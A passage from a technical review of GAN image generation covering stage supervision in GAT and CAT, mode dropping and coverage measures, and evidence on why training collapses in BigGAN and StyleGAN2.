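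The penalty reduced the average discrepancy by 39 percent in the 12-block generator and by 45 percent in a 24-block one. Rewriting fell by 43 and 46 percent respectively, and the direction values rose by 46 and 66 percent. The fall in discrepancy is expected because the penalty acts on nearly the same distance. Low discrepancy and rewriting also don't prove that the stages refine an image, because a generator that drew the complete picture in its first stage and never changed it would have neither.

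FID is a more independent test. Hyun and colleagues trained generators of equal size with and without the penalty:

| Generator | Training | FID without penalty | FID with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks | 20 epochs | 5.43 | 4.06 |
| 24 blocks | 20 epochs | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| 24 blocks | 40 epochs | 2.34 | 1.93 |

The improvements are 25, 8 and 18 percent. The 8 percent improvement could be due to chance, because when the team trained a small GAT from four different random starts, the FIDs ranged from 28.9 to 31.2, a spread of about 8 percent. The other two improvements are more convincing. Hyun and colleagues conclude that the penalty matters most for large generators and long training. The table supports the point about training time, but the larger generator gained less at 20 epochs.

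With a penalty ten times stronger, the 12-block generator had an FID of 4.45, better than with no penalty but worse than with the weaker one. The largest CAT, with 32 blocks and 960 million parameters, reached an FID of 1.56 after 60 epochs.

### Why resized images failed in GAT and worked in CAT

Resized intermediate images did worst in the GAT comparison, but CAT uses them and does much better than GAT, with an FID of 4.06 against 9.53 for 12-block models after 20 epochs. CAT's generator reached 5.43 without the consistency penalty, even though its stages contradicted one another, so most of the improvement over GAT doesn't come from the penalty.

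The main difference is probably in the discriminator. GAT's discriminator receives all the intermediate images together and scores them as one set. With resized images, it can take a shortcut and recognize a generated set by comparing the images across sizes, because the small copies of a real photograph match the large one exactly, while a generator's separate outputs don't. Its gradient then mainly pushes the generator to make its outputs match across sizes rather than look realistic. Hyun and colleagues suggested this explanation for the failed run, and expected noise to weaken the shortcut by making mismatches harder to detect.

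CAT's discriminator also processes all the sizes in one network, but a mask stops tokens of different sizes from exchanging information. When Hyun and colleagues removed both the mask and the consistency penalty, the results became far worse, and tokens drew heavily on those of other sizes. Removing the penalty alone raised FID only from 4.06 to 5.43, so most of the damage probably came from removing the mask.

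An older experiment fits this explanation. While developing StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues tried giving the discriminator shrunken copies of each finished image along with the full-size version. The copies match the full-size version whether the image is real or generated, so the discriminator can't use a mismatch as a shortcut. FID improved in five of six comparisons on faces and cars. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), which introduced GigaGAN, also reports that training at several sizes helped the generator use its low-resolution blocks more effectively and produce images that matched the text better.

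Pressure to match the sizes does harm when it comes from the discriminator but helps when it comes from a penalty, possibly because the pressure differs in strength. The penalty has a small, fixed weight, whereas nothing limits how much a discriminator relies on a mismatch. CAT did worse when the penalty's weight was ten times larger.

Part of CAT's lead over GAT could come from other differences, such as CAT's stronger penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output. Neither paper shows whether GAT's noised stages also contradict each other, because the three alignment measures come from generators with resized outputs.

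### One-step generators in late 2026

CAT's FID of 1.56 was the best among the one-step models in its comparison, but models without a discriminator soon scored better. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), published the same month, reports 1.29 for W-Flow. In October, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (Liang, Huang and Ling, 2026) reported 1.05 for TDAC. Both methods calculate how a batch of generated images should move to resemble the real ones, then fit the generator to these targets. TDAC also accounts for how hard each movement is for the generator to learn.

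Other researchers combined adversarial training with ideas from diffusion. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, trained generators of up to 112 layers. Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, trained a network called FiST to imitate a diffusion model and then refined it against a discriminator. FiST reaches 1.11 with three passes through the network and 1.47 with one. The table lists results for a single pass on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels:

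| Model | Discriminator | Supervised intermediate outputs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Yes | Yes | 2.18 |
| Adversarial flow, 112 layers | Yes | No | 1.94 |
| CAT | Yes | Yes | 1.56 |
| FiST, one pass | Yes | No | 1.47 |
| W-Flow | No | No | 1.29 |
| TDAC | No | No | 1.05 |

Small FID differences in this range don't necessarily reflect better images. Xu and Wang list a one-step model whose FID fell from 1.72 to 0.72 after further training to minimize the Fréchet distance in the features of the same classifier that FID uses. Its FID is lower than that of any many-step model they list, but this is poor evidence of image quality because the model was trained to minimize that measure.

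### Does fuller use of the layers improve the images?

In GAT, the early blocks became active and FID improved at the same time, but the active blocks may not be the reason the images improved. The guidance that activated them also gave the discriminator noisy images, which could have helped training on its own. To separate the two effects, one could give the discriminator four noised copies of the final image only. It would then receive just as much noise, but the early blocks would have no direct training signal.

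The failed run with resized images suggests that active layers are not enough. It also sent a training signal to every stage, so its early blocks were probably active, yet its FID was worse than with no intermediate outputs. Similarly, CAT's stages contributed a great deal before the consistency penalty, but much of it was rewriting.

Nor does a deep generator need intermediate supervision. Lin and colleagues got an FID of 2.38 with 28 layers. When they ran the same layers two or four times within one pass, making 56 or 112 layers in all, FID fell to 2.08 and 1.94, although the discriminator received only the final output. One likely reason is the input. GAT starts from fixed tokens, and a latent code of only 64 numbers adjusts them along the way. The generator of Lin and colleagues starts from a full grid of random noise, with as many numbers as the compressed image it produces. A further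 term in its loss, which they reduce during training, penalizes the distance between this noise and the output:

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert G(z) - z \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the grid. The first layer therefore already receives everything that distinguishes one image from another, and the generator has a reason to preserve some of it.

FID doesn't show whether the early layers of this generator are active, but GAT's block ablation could. If they are active, GAT's blocks may be idle more because of its fixed input than because it lacks intermediate supervision. If they are idle here too, a generator can make good images without them.

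FiST provides similar evidence. Its one-pass version starts with a diffusion model's weights, so its layers have useful roles before adversarial training begins, and it reaches 1.47 when only the final output is supervised. Intermediate supervision may matter mainly for generators that start from random weights.

The generator's capacity may not be the main limit. When Hyun and colleagues enlarged GAT's two networks separately, the larger discriminator improved FID more than the larger generator did. In CAT, doubling the discriminator's depth lowered the FID of a 24-block generator from 5.11 to 4.28 after 12 epochs. Idle blocks waste part of the generator, but even a generator whose blocks are all active can learn only from the discriminator's gradient.

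## Objects that a GAN leaves out

A generator can fail to produce some of the content in its training images even if all its layers contribute. Researchers call this mode dropping. A mode is a region of the data distribution where images are common, such as images of churches with people in front of them, and a generator drops the mode if it produces few or no such images.

Looking at generated images is a poor way to detect dropped modes. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, point out that nobody can remember enough of the training images to notice what is missing. A small sample can also lack an object by chance. If an object appears in one photograph out of 100, even a perfect generator has a 37 percent chance of producing 100 images without it. Comparing generated images with the nearest training images only detects copying.

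Older generative models trained by maximum likelihood were less prone to drop modes. Likelihood multiplies together the probability densities that a model assigns to the training images, so one density near zero sharply lowers the product. A GAN's loss does not include a likelihood term. Recall estimates how much of the variety in real images a generator covers, but it doesn't identify the missing content.

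### Comparing the area of each object

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) identified missing objects by comparing how many pixels each object class covered in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. The pixels were labelled by a segmentation network like the one used to label units in *GAN Dissection*. People, cars and fences covered less area in images from a Progressive GAN trained on churches than in the training photographs. Bedrooms from the same kind of GAN had too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

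The Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD) summarizes these differences in one number. It has the same formula as FID but uses object areas instead of a classifier's features:

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ hold the mean area of each class in the generated and the training images, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the covariances of these areas. Bau and colleagues also compared two random samples of real bedrooms, to measure how much of the distance comes from sampling alone:

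| Images compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

For churches, the distance between two real samples was 2.57. The differences between the three GANs are therefore much too large to be sampling noise, and even StyleGAN is clearly further from the real bedrooms than a second real sample is. WGAN-GP produced too little bed, curtain and cushion. StyleGAN produced about the right amount of these but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

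The lists of classes are more useful than the total because the formula squares the differences, which gives most weight to large objects. If a generator's mean area is off by 10 units for beds and by 1 unit for people, beds add 100 to the score and people add 1. A generator could leave out people entirely and its FSD might hardly change.

The area segmented as people may also be low because the generator draws fewer people, draws them smaller, or draws them so badly that the segmentation network doesn't recognize them.

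### Layer inversion

To see what happens to the missing objects, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contain them and searched for the closest image the generator could produce. Gradient descent on the latent code works for small generators, but it gets stuck on poor solutions in a 15-layer Progressive GAN.

They therefore split the generator after an early layer, here the fourth:

$$G(z) = G_f(g_4(g_3(g_2(g_1(z)))))$$

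The functions $g_1$ to $g_4$ are the early layers, and $G_f$ is all the later layers combined. Every image from the full generator $G$ is also an output of $G_f$ for some set of fourth-layer feature maps $r$. So if no $r$ makes $G_f$ produce an image, no latent code $z$ makes $G$ produce it. Searching for $r$ is also easier than searching for $z$, because fewer layers lie between $r$ and the image.

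The method, called layer inversion, has four steps:

1. Train a small network for each early layer, and one for $G_f$, to recover the input from the output. The training data come from the generator itself, so the correct inputs are known.
2. Chain these networks in reverse order and fine-tune them together. The result is an encoder $E$ that makes a first guess at the latent code of a photograph $x$, $z_0 = E(x)$.
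3. Run the early layers on $z_0$, add a correction $\delta_i$ to the output of each, and adjust the corrections by gradient descent.
4. Pass the resulting feature maps through $G_f$, then compare the reconstruction with the photograph.

The third step minimizes

$$\ell(x, G_f(r)) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between the photograph and the reconstruction, both in pixels and in the features of VGG. The second term is a regularizer, which penalizes large corrections and so keeps $r$ close to feature maps that the early layers can produce. Bau and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 1.

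In the reconstructions, the generator left out large human figures and fences rather than distorting them, and the scene still looked plausible. It also replaced some unfamiliar content with familiar content. For example, the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

Clean omission isn't the only way that GANs fail on difficult content, as StyleGAN2's badly drawn microphones show.

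### What a failed reconstruction proves

The argument about $G_f$ is valid, but it assumes that no suitable feature maps exist, and the experiment shows only that the search didn't find any. The search may have stopped at a poor solution, or the regularizer may have penalized suitable feature maps too heavily. Suppose drawing a person would reduce $\ell$ by 0.5 but require corrections with a penalty of 0.8. The search would then leave the person out even if $G_f$ could draw one.

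Without the regularizer, the search could find fourth-layer feature maps that no latent code produces, because these maps hold 64 times as many numbers as the latent code. The reconstruction might then include a person even though the full generator never generates one. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a reconstruction can be better than anything the full generator can produce, and they use the method only to find omissions.

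As a control, the inversion method was applied to 100 generated images, for which a perfect solution exists. It reconstructed them with an accuracy above 99 percent, while adjusting the latent code directly gave poor results. The encoder's first guess alone produced fourth-layer feature maps that had a 95.5 percent correlation with the true ones.

This rules out a general failure of the search, but generated images are the easiest case. The encoder learned from such images, so its guess is close to the solution, and the regularizer does little harm because the corrections needed are small. For a photograph with a person in it, the guess may be much worse and the best feature maps further away, where the penalty is larger. A harder control would add known corrections of increasing size to the early layers, generate images from the result, and measure how far from the encoder's guess the search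 still succeeds. Repeating the photograph experiment with a smaller $\lambda$ would show whether people then appear in the reconstructions.

The segmentation statistics, which don't depend on the search, also show too few people and fences. Together, the two methods give strong evidence that the church generator rarely draws these objects, but they don't show that it can't. The architecture is evidently not the obstacle, since the Progressive GAN trained on conference rooms draws people and even has separate units for their heads and bodies.

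### Why some classes go missing

Bau and colleagues do not determine why the generator omits some objects. Rarity can't fully explain it, because the generator omits people more than fountains, even though people are more common in the church photographs. Researchers have proposed several more general causes of mode dropping.

#### Discriminators of limited size

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator with $p$ parameters can't reliably detect a lack of variety. Take a random set of $m$ images from the real distribution, where, up to constants,

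$$m \approx \frac{p \log p}{\epsilon^2}$$

With high probability, no discriminator with $p$ parameters can distinguish this set of $m$ images from the whole distribution by more than a small margin $\epsilon$. Only a limited number of discriminators of that size differ meaningfully, and on a large enough set, each one's average output is close to its average on the full distribution. A generator could therefore win the game by producing only those $m$ images. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

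The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but it doesn't show that training reaches it. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, therefore used the birthday paradox to look for repetition in real GANs. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a sample of $s$ images has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator can produce roughly $s^2$ distinct images.

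Arora and Zhang had software pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, then judged by eye whether any were duplicates. A sample of about 400 images from an early convolutional GAN trained on celebrity faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that the GAN could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. The duplicates weren't copies of training images. When Arora and Zhang enlarged only the discriminator, the estimated variety grew almost in proportion to its size and then levelled off. They call the duplicate test a crude first test, and a few very frequent images could also produce early duplicates.

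Limited discriminators explain repetition better than they explain missing people. A random set of $m$ church photographs would contain people about as often as the full collection does, so a generator that produced only that set wouldn't omit them. The limit also isn't inevitable. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) reports that a generator learned synthetic distributions closely when its discriminator was designed to suit it. The paper attributes the worse results of ordinary discriminators in one such test to poor optimization rather than to a statistical limit.

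#### The loss function

Most GANs train the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$, which avoids the vanishing gradients of the original loss. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the generator then follows the gradient of

$$KL(p_g \,\|\, p_r) - 2\,JSD(p_g \,\|\, p_r)$$

where $p_g$ and $p_r$ are the generated and real distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) treats the two distributions alike, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) does not:

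$$KL(p_g \,\|\, p_r) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\log \frac{p_g(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence here averages over generated images only, so missing content adds little to it. If 10 percent of the real images contain people, and a generator omits these but reproduces the rest in the right proportions, the divergence is $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11. With the distributions in the opposite order, as in maximum likelihood, it would be infinite. The GAN's version becomes infinite when the generator produces content that never occurs in real images. Arjovsky and Bottou conclude that this loss favours realistic images over variety.

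However, the conditions of the proof are hard to meet. The proof requires both distributions to have densities, but according to the same paper, real and generated images lie on thin surfaces that barely intersect. If so, both versions of the KL divergence are infinite.

There is also direct evidence that the loss is not the main cause. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that GANs trained to minimize the KL divergence in the maximum-likelihood direction still tend to produce only a few modes.

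#### Randomness in training

That factor could be chance. Each training step uses a small random batch of photographs and new random latent codes. If 2 percent of the photographs contain people, 36 percent of batches of 50 contain none, so the discriminator receives photographs of people only irregularly.

Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, tested what happens with almost no randomness. They trained GANs on 12,800 images of 32 by 32 pixels and used a fixed set of 12,800 latent codes instead of drawing new ones. In their most stable setting, each batch had 3,200 images, which performed about as well as using all the images at once. They then reduced the batch size or added noise to the codes. To measure mode dropping, they took 200 training images and found the generated image closest to each. The table gives the average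 pixel difference, with pixel values running from 0 to 255:

| Batch size | Noise in latent codes | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | No | 1.55 | 4.88 | 6.57 |
| 800 | No | 3.26 | 8.43 | 10.72 |
| 200 | No | 7.84 | 24.71 | 28.38 |
| 50 | No | 9.36 | 29.49 | 32.57 |
| 3,200 | Yes | 7.15 | 32.16 | 33.90 |

With little randomness and the usual loss, the generator reproduced nearly every training image, so the loss doesn't force a GAN to drop modes. But the generator had memorized its training set, and most generators are meant to produce new images. The result also doesn't refute the theorem about limited discriminators, because 12,800 small images may be few enough for a discriminator of ordinary size to check.

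Randomness has the best experimental support as an explanation, because Yazici and colleagues varied it directly and the omissions changed with it. But it doesn't explain why the generator omits people more than fountains. People may be harder to draw because they vary in pose and clothing, and a generator can avoid the discriminator's penalty for bad figures by drawing none. Training the church generator with several batch sizes and discriminator sizes, then comparing the area each object class covers, would show which change makes it draw more people.

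### Many codes, nearly the same image

A generator can also cover every mode and still lack variety. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes mode dropping from many-to-one collapse, in which many different latent codes give nearly the same image. A bedroom generator with this fault might produce every kind of bed, but only one version of each.

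Recall can miss this fault because it uses spheres around the generated images, and a few widely spaced images have large spheres that contain many real ones. Coverage is the share of spheres around real images that contain at least one generated image. On a simple distribution of points around a ring, a GAN with a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output had a recall of 0.948 but a coverage of 0.372. Its points reached most of the ring but clustered in a few arcs.

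Lin and colleagues add a second network that receives a generated image and must identify which latent code in the batch produced it. The generator's loss includes this network's error, so the generator is penalized when different codes produce similar images. On the ring, this raised coverage to 0.851 without the steepness penalty and 0.841 with it. For a StyleGAN2 trained on CIFAR-10, coverage rose from 0.637 to 0.731 while recall stayed almost the same, at 0.425 and 0.423.

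When the training also used data augmentation, which alters the images shown to the discriminator, coverage rose only from 0.780 to 0.784. Lin and colleagues argue that augmentation hides many-to-one collapse without fixing it. The scores are equally consistent with augmentation having mostly fixed it, because coverage measures where the images lie, not which latent codes produced them. Comparing images from distant latent codes, with and without augmentation, would test this more directly.

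#### Matching real and generated images one to one

Coverage can itself be too generous. If three real images are close together and one generated image falls inside all three spheres, coverage counts all three real images as covered. *CADMA* (2026), a newer coverage measure, allows each generated image to count for only one real image. It compares equal numbers $N$ of real and generated images and finds the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs, $N_{\text{mat}}$. From this it computes three scores:

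$$C_{\text{cap}} = \frac{N_{\text{mat}}}{N} \qquad D_{\text{drop}} = \frac{N_{\text{cov}} - N_{\text{mat}}}{N} \qquad D_{\text{collapse}} = \frac{M_{\text{cov}} - N_{\text{mat}}}{N}$$

Here $N_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of real images with at least one generated image in their sphere, and $M_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of generated images inside at least one sphere. In the example with three real images, only one pair is possible, so two real images add to the dropping score. With one real image and three generated images in its sphere, two generated images add to the collapse score.

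The name "dropping" is misleading here, because this score excludes content that is missing entirely. If a generator never draws anything like a certain photograph, the photograph isn't in $N_{\text{cov}}$ and lowers only $C_{\text{cap}}$. The share of real images with no generated image nearby is $1 - C_{\text{cap}} - D_{\text{drop}}$, which the table adds to the published scores for four bedroom generators:

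| Generator | $C_{\text{cap}}$ | $D_{\text{drop}}$ | Nothing nearby | $D_{\text{collapse}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 0.465 | 0.217 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| Projected GAN | 0.109 | 0.179 | 0.712 | 0.240 |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 0.439 | 0.260 | 0.301 | 0.031 |
| ADMNet-dropout (diffusion) | 0.687 | 0.085 | 0.228 | 0.015 |

Projected GAN has a lower dropping score than StyleGAN even though it produces nothing similar to 71 percent of the real bedrooms. The fourth column is therefore the better measure of the omissions that Bau and colleagues studied. StyleGAN covers the real bedrooms slightly better than DDPM, an early diffusion model, but has a much higher collapse score. The figures are more useful for comparing models than as absolute shares, because small spheres lower $C_{\text{cap}}$ even when both sets are real images.

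*CADMA* can also show which individual photographs have no match. For a StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, these included roosters and old-fashioned aircraft, while the generator made too many red cars. Unlike segmentation statistics, the method doesn't require a list of object classes, but a person has to work out what the unmatched photographs have in common.

### Harm to a classifier

Missing variety matters when people use generated images as training data. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, Gupta and Brown (2026) trained a classifier on 37 breeds of cats and dogs after reducing three cat breeds to 20 training images each and five others to 50 each. For each of these eight breeds, they trained FastGAN, a GAN designed for small collections, and added 500 of its images to the classifier's training set.

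This made the classifier worse at recognizing the rare breeds. The gap in accuracy between common and rare breeds grew from 12.8 to 15.4 percentage points, on average over three training runs. For the breeds with 20 images, the generated pictures formed two or three tight clusters away from the real photographs in the classifier's feature space. Gupta and Brown interpret this clustering as mode collapse and attribute the classifier's lower accuracy on rare breeds to it.

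Poor image quality could explain the result just as well as a lack of variety. The FIDs for these three breeds were between 215 and 348, and clusters far from the real photographs suggest unrealistic images. Adding 500 rotated, recoloured or blurred copies of the real photographs also widened the average gap, to 14.8 points, so some of the harm may come from adding so many images based on so few originals. Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the same photographs narrowed the gap to 11.1 points, though three runs were too few to establish the improvement statistically. It had also been pretrained on a huge image collection, whereas FastGAN had only the 20 or 50 photographs.

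## Why GAN training collapses: evidence from weights and gradients

When GAN training collapses, image quality can fall from its best level to its worst within a few hundred steps. This differs from failing to draw one type of object, since a generator that leaves out people can still draw good churches. The evidence about what causes collapse comes from weights and gradients recorded during training.

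The most detailed study concerns BigGAN, which draws images of a requested ImageNet class. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, started from a GAN that trained reliably. They then increased the batch size and the number of channels in each layer. The table includes the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes:

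| Batch size | Channels | Inception Score | FID | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Standard | 52.5 | 18.65 | None in 1,000,000 steps |
| 512 | Standard | 58.8 | 15.30 | None in 1,000,000 steps |
| 1,024 | Standard | 63.0 | 14.88 | None in 1,000,000 steps |
| 2,048 | Standard | 76.9 | 12.39 | After 732,000 steps |
| 2,048 | 50 percent more | 93.0 | 9.54 | After about 295,000 steps |

The changes that improved the images also made training collapse, and the best model in the table collapsed soonest. The scores for the models that collapsed come from copies of the networks saved just before the collapse.

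### Singular values in BigGAN's generator

Brock and colleagues recorded many statistics of the weights, gradients and losses, looking for one that would give advance warning. The most informative were the three largest singular values of each layer's weight matrix. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches its input in a particular direction. Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

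The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and it stretches inputs in other directions by factors between these two. A layer with one very large singular value can amplify one pattern in its input far more than the rest.

In most of the generator's layers, the largest singular value stayed stable, but in a few it grew throughout training and exploded when training collapsed. The affected layer was typically the first, a non-convolutional layer that turns the latent code into the first small grid. Collapse did not occur at a fixed value, so the growth can be used to identify a network at risk but not to predict when it will fail.

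To find out whether the growth causes the collapse, Brock and colleagues held the values down. One method subtracts the excess in the most stretched direction:

$$W' = W - \max(0,\ \sigma_0 - \sigma_{\text{clamp}})\, v_0 u_0^\top$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the largest singular value, $\sigma_{\text{clamp}}$ is the permitted maximum, $u_0$ is the input direction that the matrix stretches most, and $v_0$ is the direction of the resulting output. With a maximum of 2, the example matrix becomes

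$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has singular values of 2 and 1. Another method added a penalty to the loss that pulled $\sigma_0$ towards a target. Both stopped the explosion, and some versions slightly improved the images, but training still collapsed with every combination they tried. One run with such a penalty collapsed after 125,000 steps, while a typical unmodified run lasted 200,000.

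The exploding values are therefore a symptom, or at most one of several contributors. This is less surprising given that BigGAN uses spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value before applying it. The values that exploded were those before the division, so they need not have amplified the signal.

### The discriminator's role

The discriminator's singular values, by contrast, were noisy, with sudden jumps followed by slow declines, and they rose only moderately at the collapse. Its loss drifted towards zero during training and then jumped. Neither the noise nor the low loss can be used to predict when collapse will happen, and the jump in loss comes too late to be a warning.

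Interventions were more revealing. Brock and colleagues went back to copies saved 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse, changed one setting and resumed training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher learning rate in either network | Immediate collapse |
| Lower learning rate in the discriminator | Immediate collapse |
| Lower learning rate in the generator | Later collapse, but the images stopped improving or got worse |
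| Generator frozen | Discriminator stable, loss falling slowly towards zero |
| Discriminator frozen | Immediate collapse of the generator |

In the last case, the discriminator's loss rose above 300, when it is normally between 0 and 3. A fixed discriminator presumably mistakes some kinds of generated images for real ones, and training pushes the generator towards producing them unless the discriminator keeps adapting. But the experiment doesn't show that the discriminator stops adapting in an ordinary run. Updating the discriminator more times per generator update either had no effect or delayed the collapse but reduced image quality.

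#### The price of stability

Brock and colleagues did manage to prevent collapse by restricting the discriminator. They used a gradient penalty called $R_1$, which makes its output change less steeply around real images:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\lVert \nabla_x D(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_x D(x)$ measures how fast the discriminator's output changes as the pixels of $x$ change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual strength of 10, training was stable but the Inception Score fell by 45 percent. At a strength of 1, the weakest that prevented sudden collapse, the score still fell by 20 percent. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a layer during training, also stabilized the discriminator but greatly reduced performance. Brock and colleagues got better images by leaving out these restrictions and stopping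 training before it collapsed.

The trade-off shows that the discriminator plays a role in collapse, but not what goes wrong in it. A strong penalty also slows learning in general, so a network trained with one may avoid collapse only because it never reaches the stage at which the others collapse.

#### Testing for memorization

Because the discriminator's loss approached zero, Brock and colleagues suspected that it was memorizing its training photographs. They tested discriminators from before the collapse on ImageNet's training photographs and on its validation photographs, which were not used in training. Accuracy was above 98 percent on the training photographs but only 50 to 55 percent on the validation photographs, so the discriminators mistook almost half of the validation photographs for generated images.

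This is strong evidence of memorization, and it suggests a mechanism for the noise in the singular values. Once the discriminator classifies every real training image confidently, those images produce almost no gradient. The generated images then push the discriminator's outputs in one direction until it misclassifies many real images, and the next update is a large correction.

Tests gave this explanation little support. If real images stop contributing to the gradient, a loss that requires a wider margin between real and generated images should help, because more real images would keep contributing. But widening the margin up to threefold neither prevented collapse nor reduced the noise. Using a smaller discriminator, which should memorize less, made training worse.

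The memorization test also gave the same result whatever regularization the networks had. Some of that regularization prevents collapse, so a discriminator can apparently memorize its data without collapsing. Memorization may still be necessary for collapse. When Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on 292 million photographs from JFT-300M, a Google collection far larger than ImageNet, training remained stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps. That collection would be much harder for a discriminator to memorize, but its photographs are also more varied. Training on random subsets of different sizes would separate the effect of size from that of variety, because only the number of images would change.

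### The conditioning of the generator's Jacobian

The singular values of single layers don't describe what the generator does as a whole. For that, one can use its Jacobian, a table with a row for each pixel value and a column for each latent coordinate:

$$(J_z)_{ij} = \frac{\partial G(z)_i}{\partial z_j}$$

Each entry is the rate at which pixel value $i$ changes with latent coordinate $j$. If the example matrix $W$ were the Jacobian of a generator with two latent coordinates and two pixels, a small step along (1, 1) would change the image three times as much as an equal step along (1, −1).

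Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, measure this imbalance with the condition number, which is the largest squared singular value divided by the smallest. In the example, it is 9/1 = 9. A generator with a very high condition number is badly conditioned, meaning that some changes to the latent code transform the image while others barely change it.

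Ten GANs trained on handwritten digits differed only in their random starting weights. The condition number rose quickly in all of them, then fell in about half and stayed high or kept rising in the rest. The four runs with the lowest condition numbers also had the four best scores, and one run moved from the bad group to the good one on both measures at about the same time. The badly conditioned generators often left out one of the ten digits. When GANs were trained on photographs, the scores of some badly conditioned runs never rose.

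#### Clamping as a test of causation

To test whether bad conditioning causes bad scores, Odena and colleagues introduced Jacobian Clamping. It takes a latent code $z$ and a nearby code $z'$ and measures how much the image changes relative to the code:

$$Q = \frac{\lVert G(z) - G(z') \rVert}{\lVert z - z' \rVert}$$

Clamping adds a penalty to the generator's loss whenever $Q$ is below 1 or above 20. With clamping, all ten runs on digits fell in the good group, as did all ten on one set of photographs and nine of ten on another. Clamping improved the average run but not the best runs. It also prevented a collapse in a different GAN, WGAN-GP, when the discriminator received only one update per generator update instead of the usual five.

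In the one run that failed, clamping had also failed to keep $Q$ within its limits. Odena and colleagues take this as weak evidence that clamping works by improving the generator's conditioning. However, $Q$ can be within its limits even when the condition number is infinite. For example, if a generator stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to zero, a diagonal step between them gives a $Q$ of about 7. Clamping may therefore help by limiting how sharply the image can change, regardless of how evenly it changes across directions.

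Good conditioning doesn't guarantee good images either. Odena and colleagues trained a generator without a discriminator to reproduce 10,000 digit images, half of them copies of a single image of a 4. The generator's condition number was lower than those of the good GANs, but it drew mostly indistinct fours and nines from new latent codes. The condition number is best treated as an early sign of which GAN runs will turn out badly. The interventions make it likely that conditioning plays a causal role, but mostly in small networks that never trained well. BigGAN fails differently, collapsing suddenly after a long period of improvement.

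### Path length regularization in StyleGAN2

Karras and colleagues applied the same idea to a large generator, StyleGAN2. They had noticed that perceptual path length, which is low when the image changes smoothly with the latent code, was lower for generators that produced better-formed objects. They suggest that this happens because the discriminator penalizes broken images, so the generator improves fastest by stretching the region of latent space that gives good images. This squeezes the bad images into small regions where the image changes abruptly, and the accumulated distortion makes further training harder.

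Simply minimizing the path length would push the generator towards drawing the same image for every code. Karras and colleagues therefore penalize unevenness in the response instead of its size:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\,y}\left(\lVert J_w^\top y \rVert_2 - a\right)^2$$

Here $w$ is StyleGAN's second latent code, $J_w$ is the generator's Jacobian with respect to $w$, and $y$ is an image of random noise. The length $\lVert J_w^\top y \rVert$ measures how strongly the generator can change the image in the direction $y$, and $a$ is a running average of these lengths. For the example matrix and directions $y$ of length 1, the lengths range from 1 to 3. If $a = 2$, the penalty is 1 at each extreme, while a generator that stretches every direction by 2 has no penalty.

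Unlike spectral normalization, which limits only the largest singular value, this penalty acts on all of them. Adding spectral normalization to StyleGAN2's generator always made FID worse. The path length regularizer had mixed results:

| Training images | Regularizer | Perceptual path length | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | 158.0 | 4.38 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| Faces | Yes | 122.5 | 4.34 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
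| Cars | No | 981.6 | 2.83 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| Cars | Yes | 651.2 | 3.43 | 0.697 | 0.452 |

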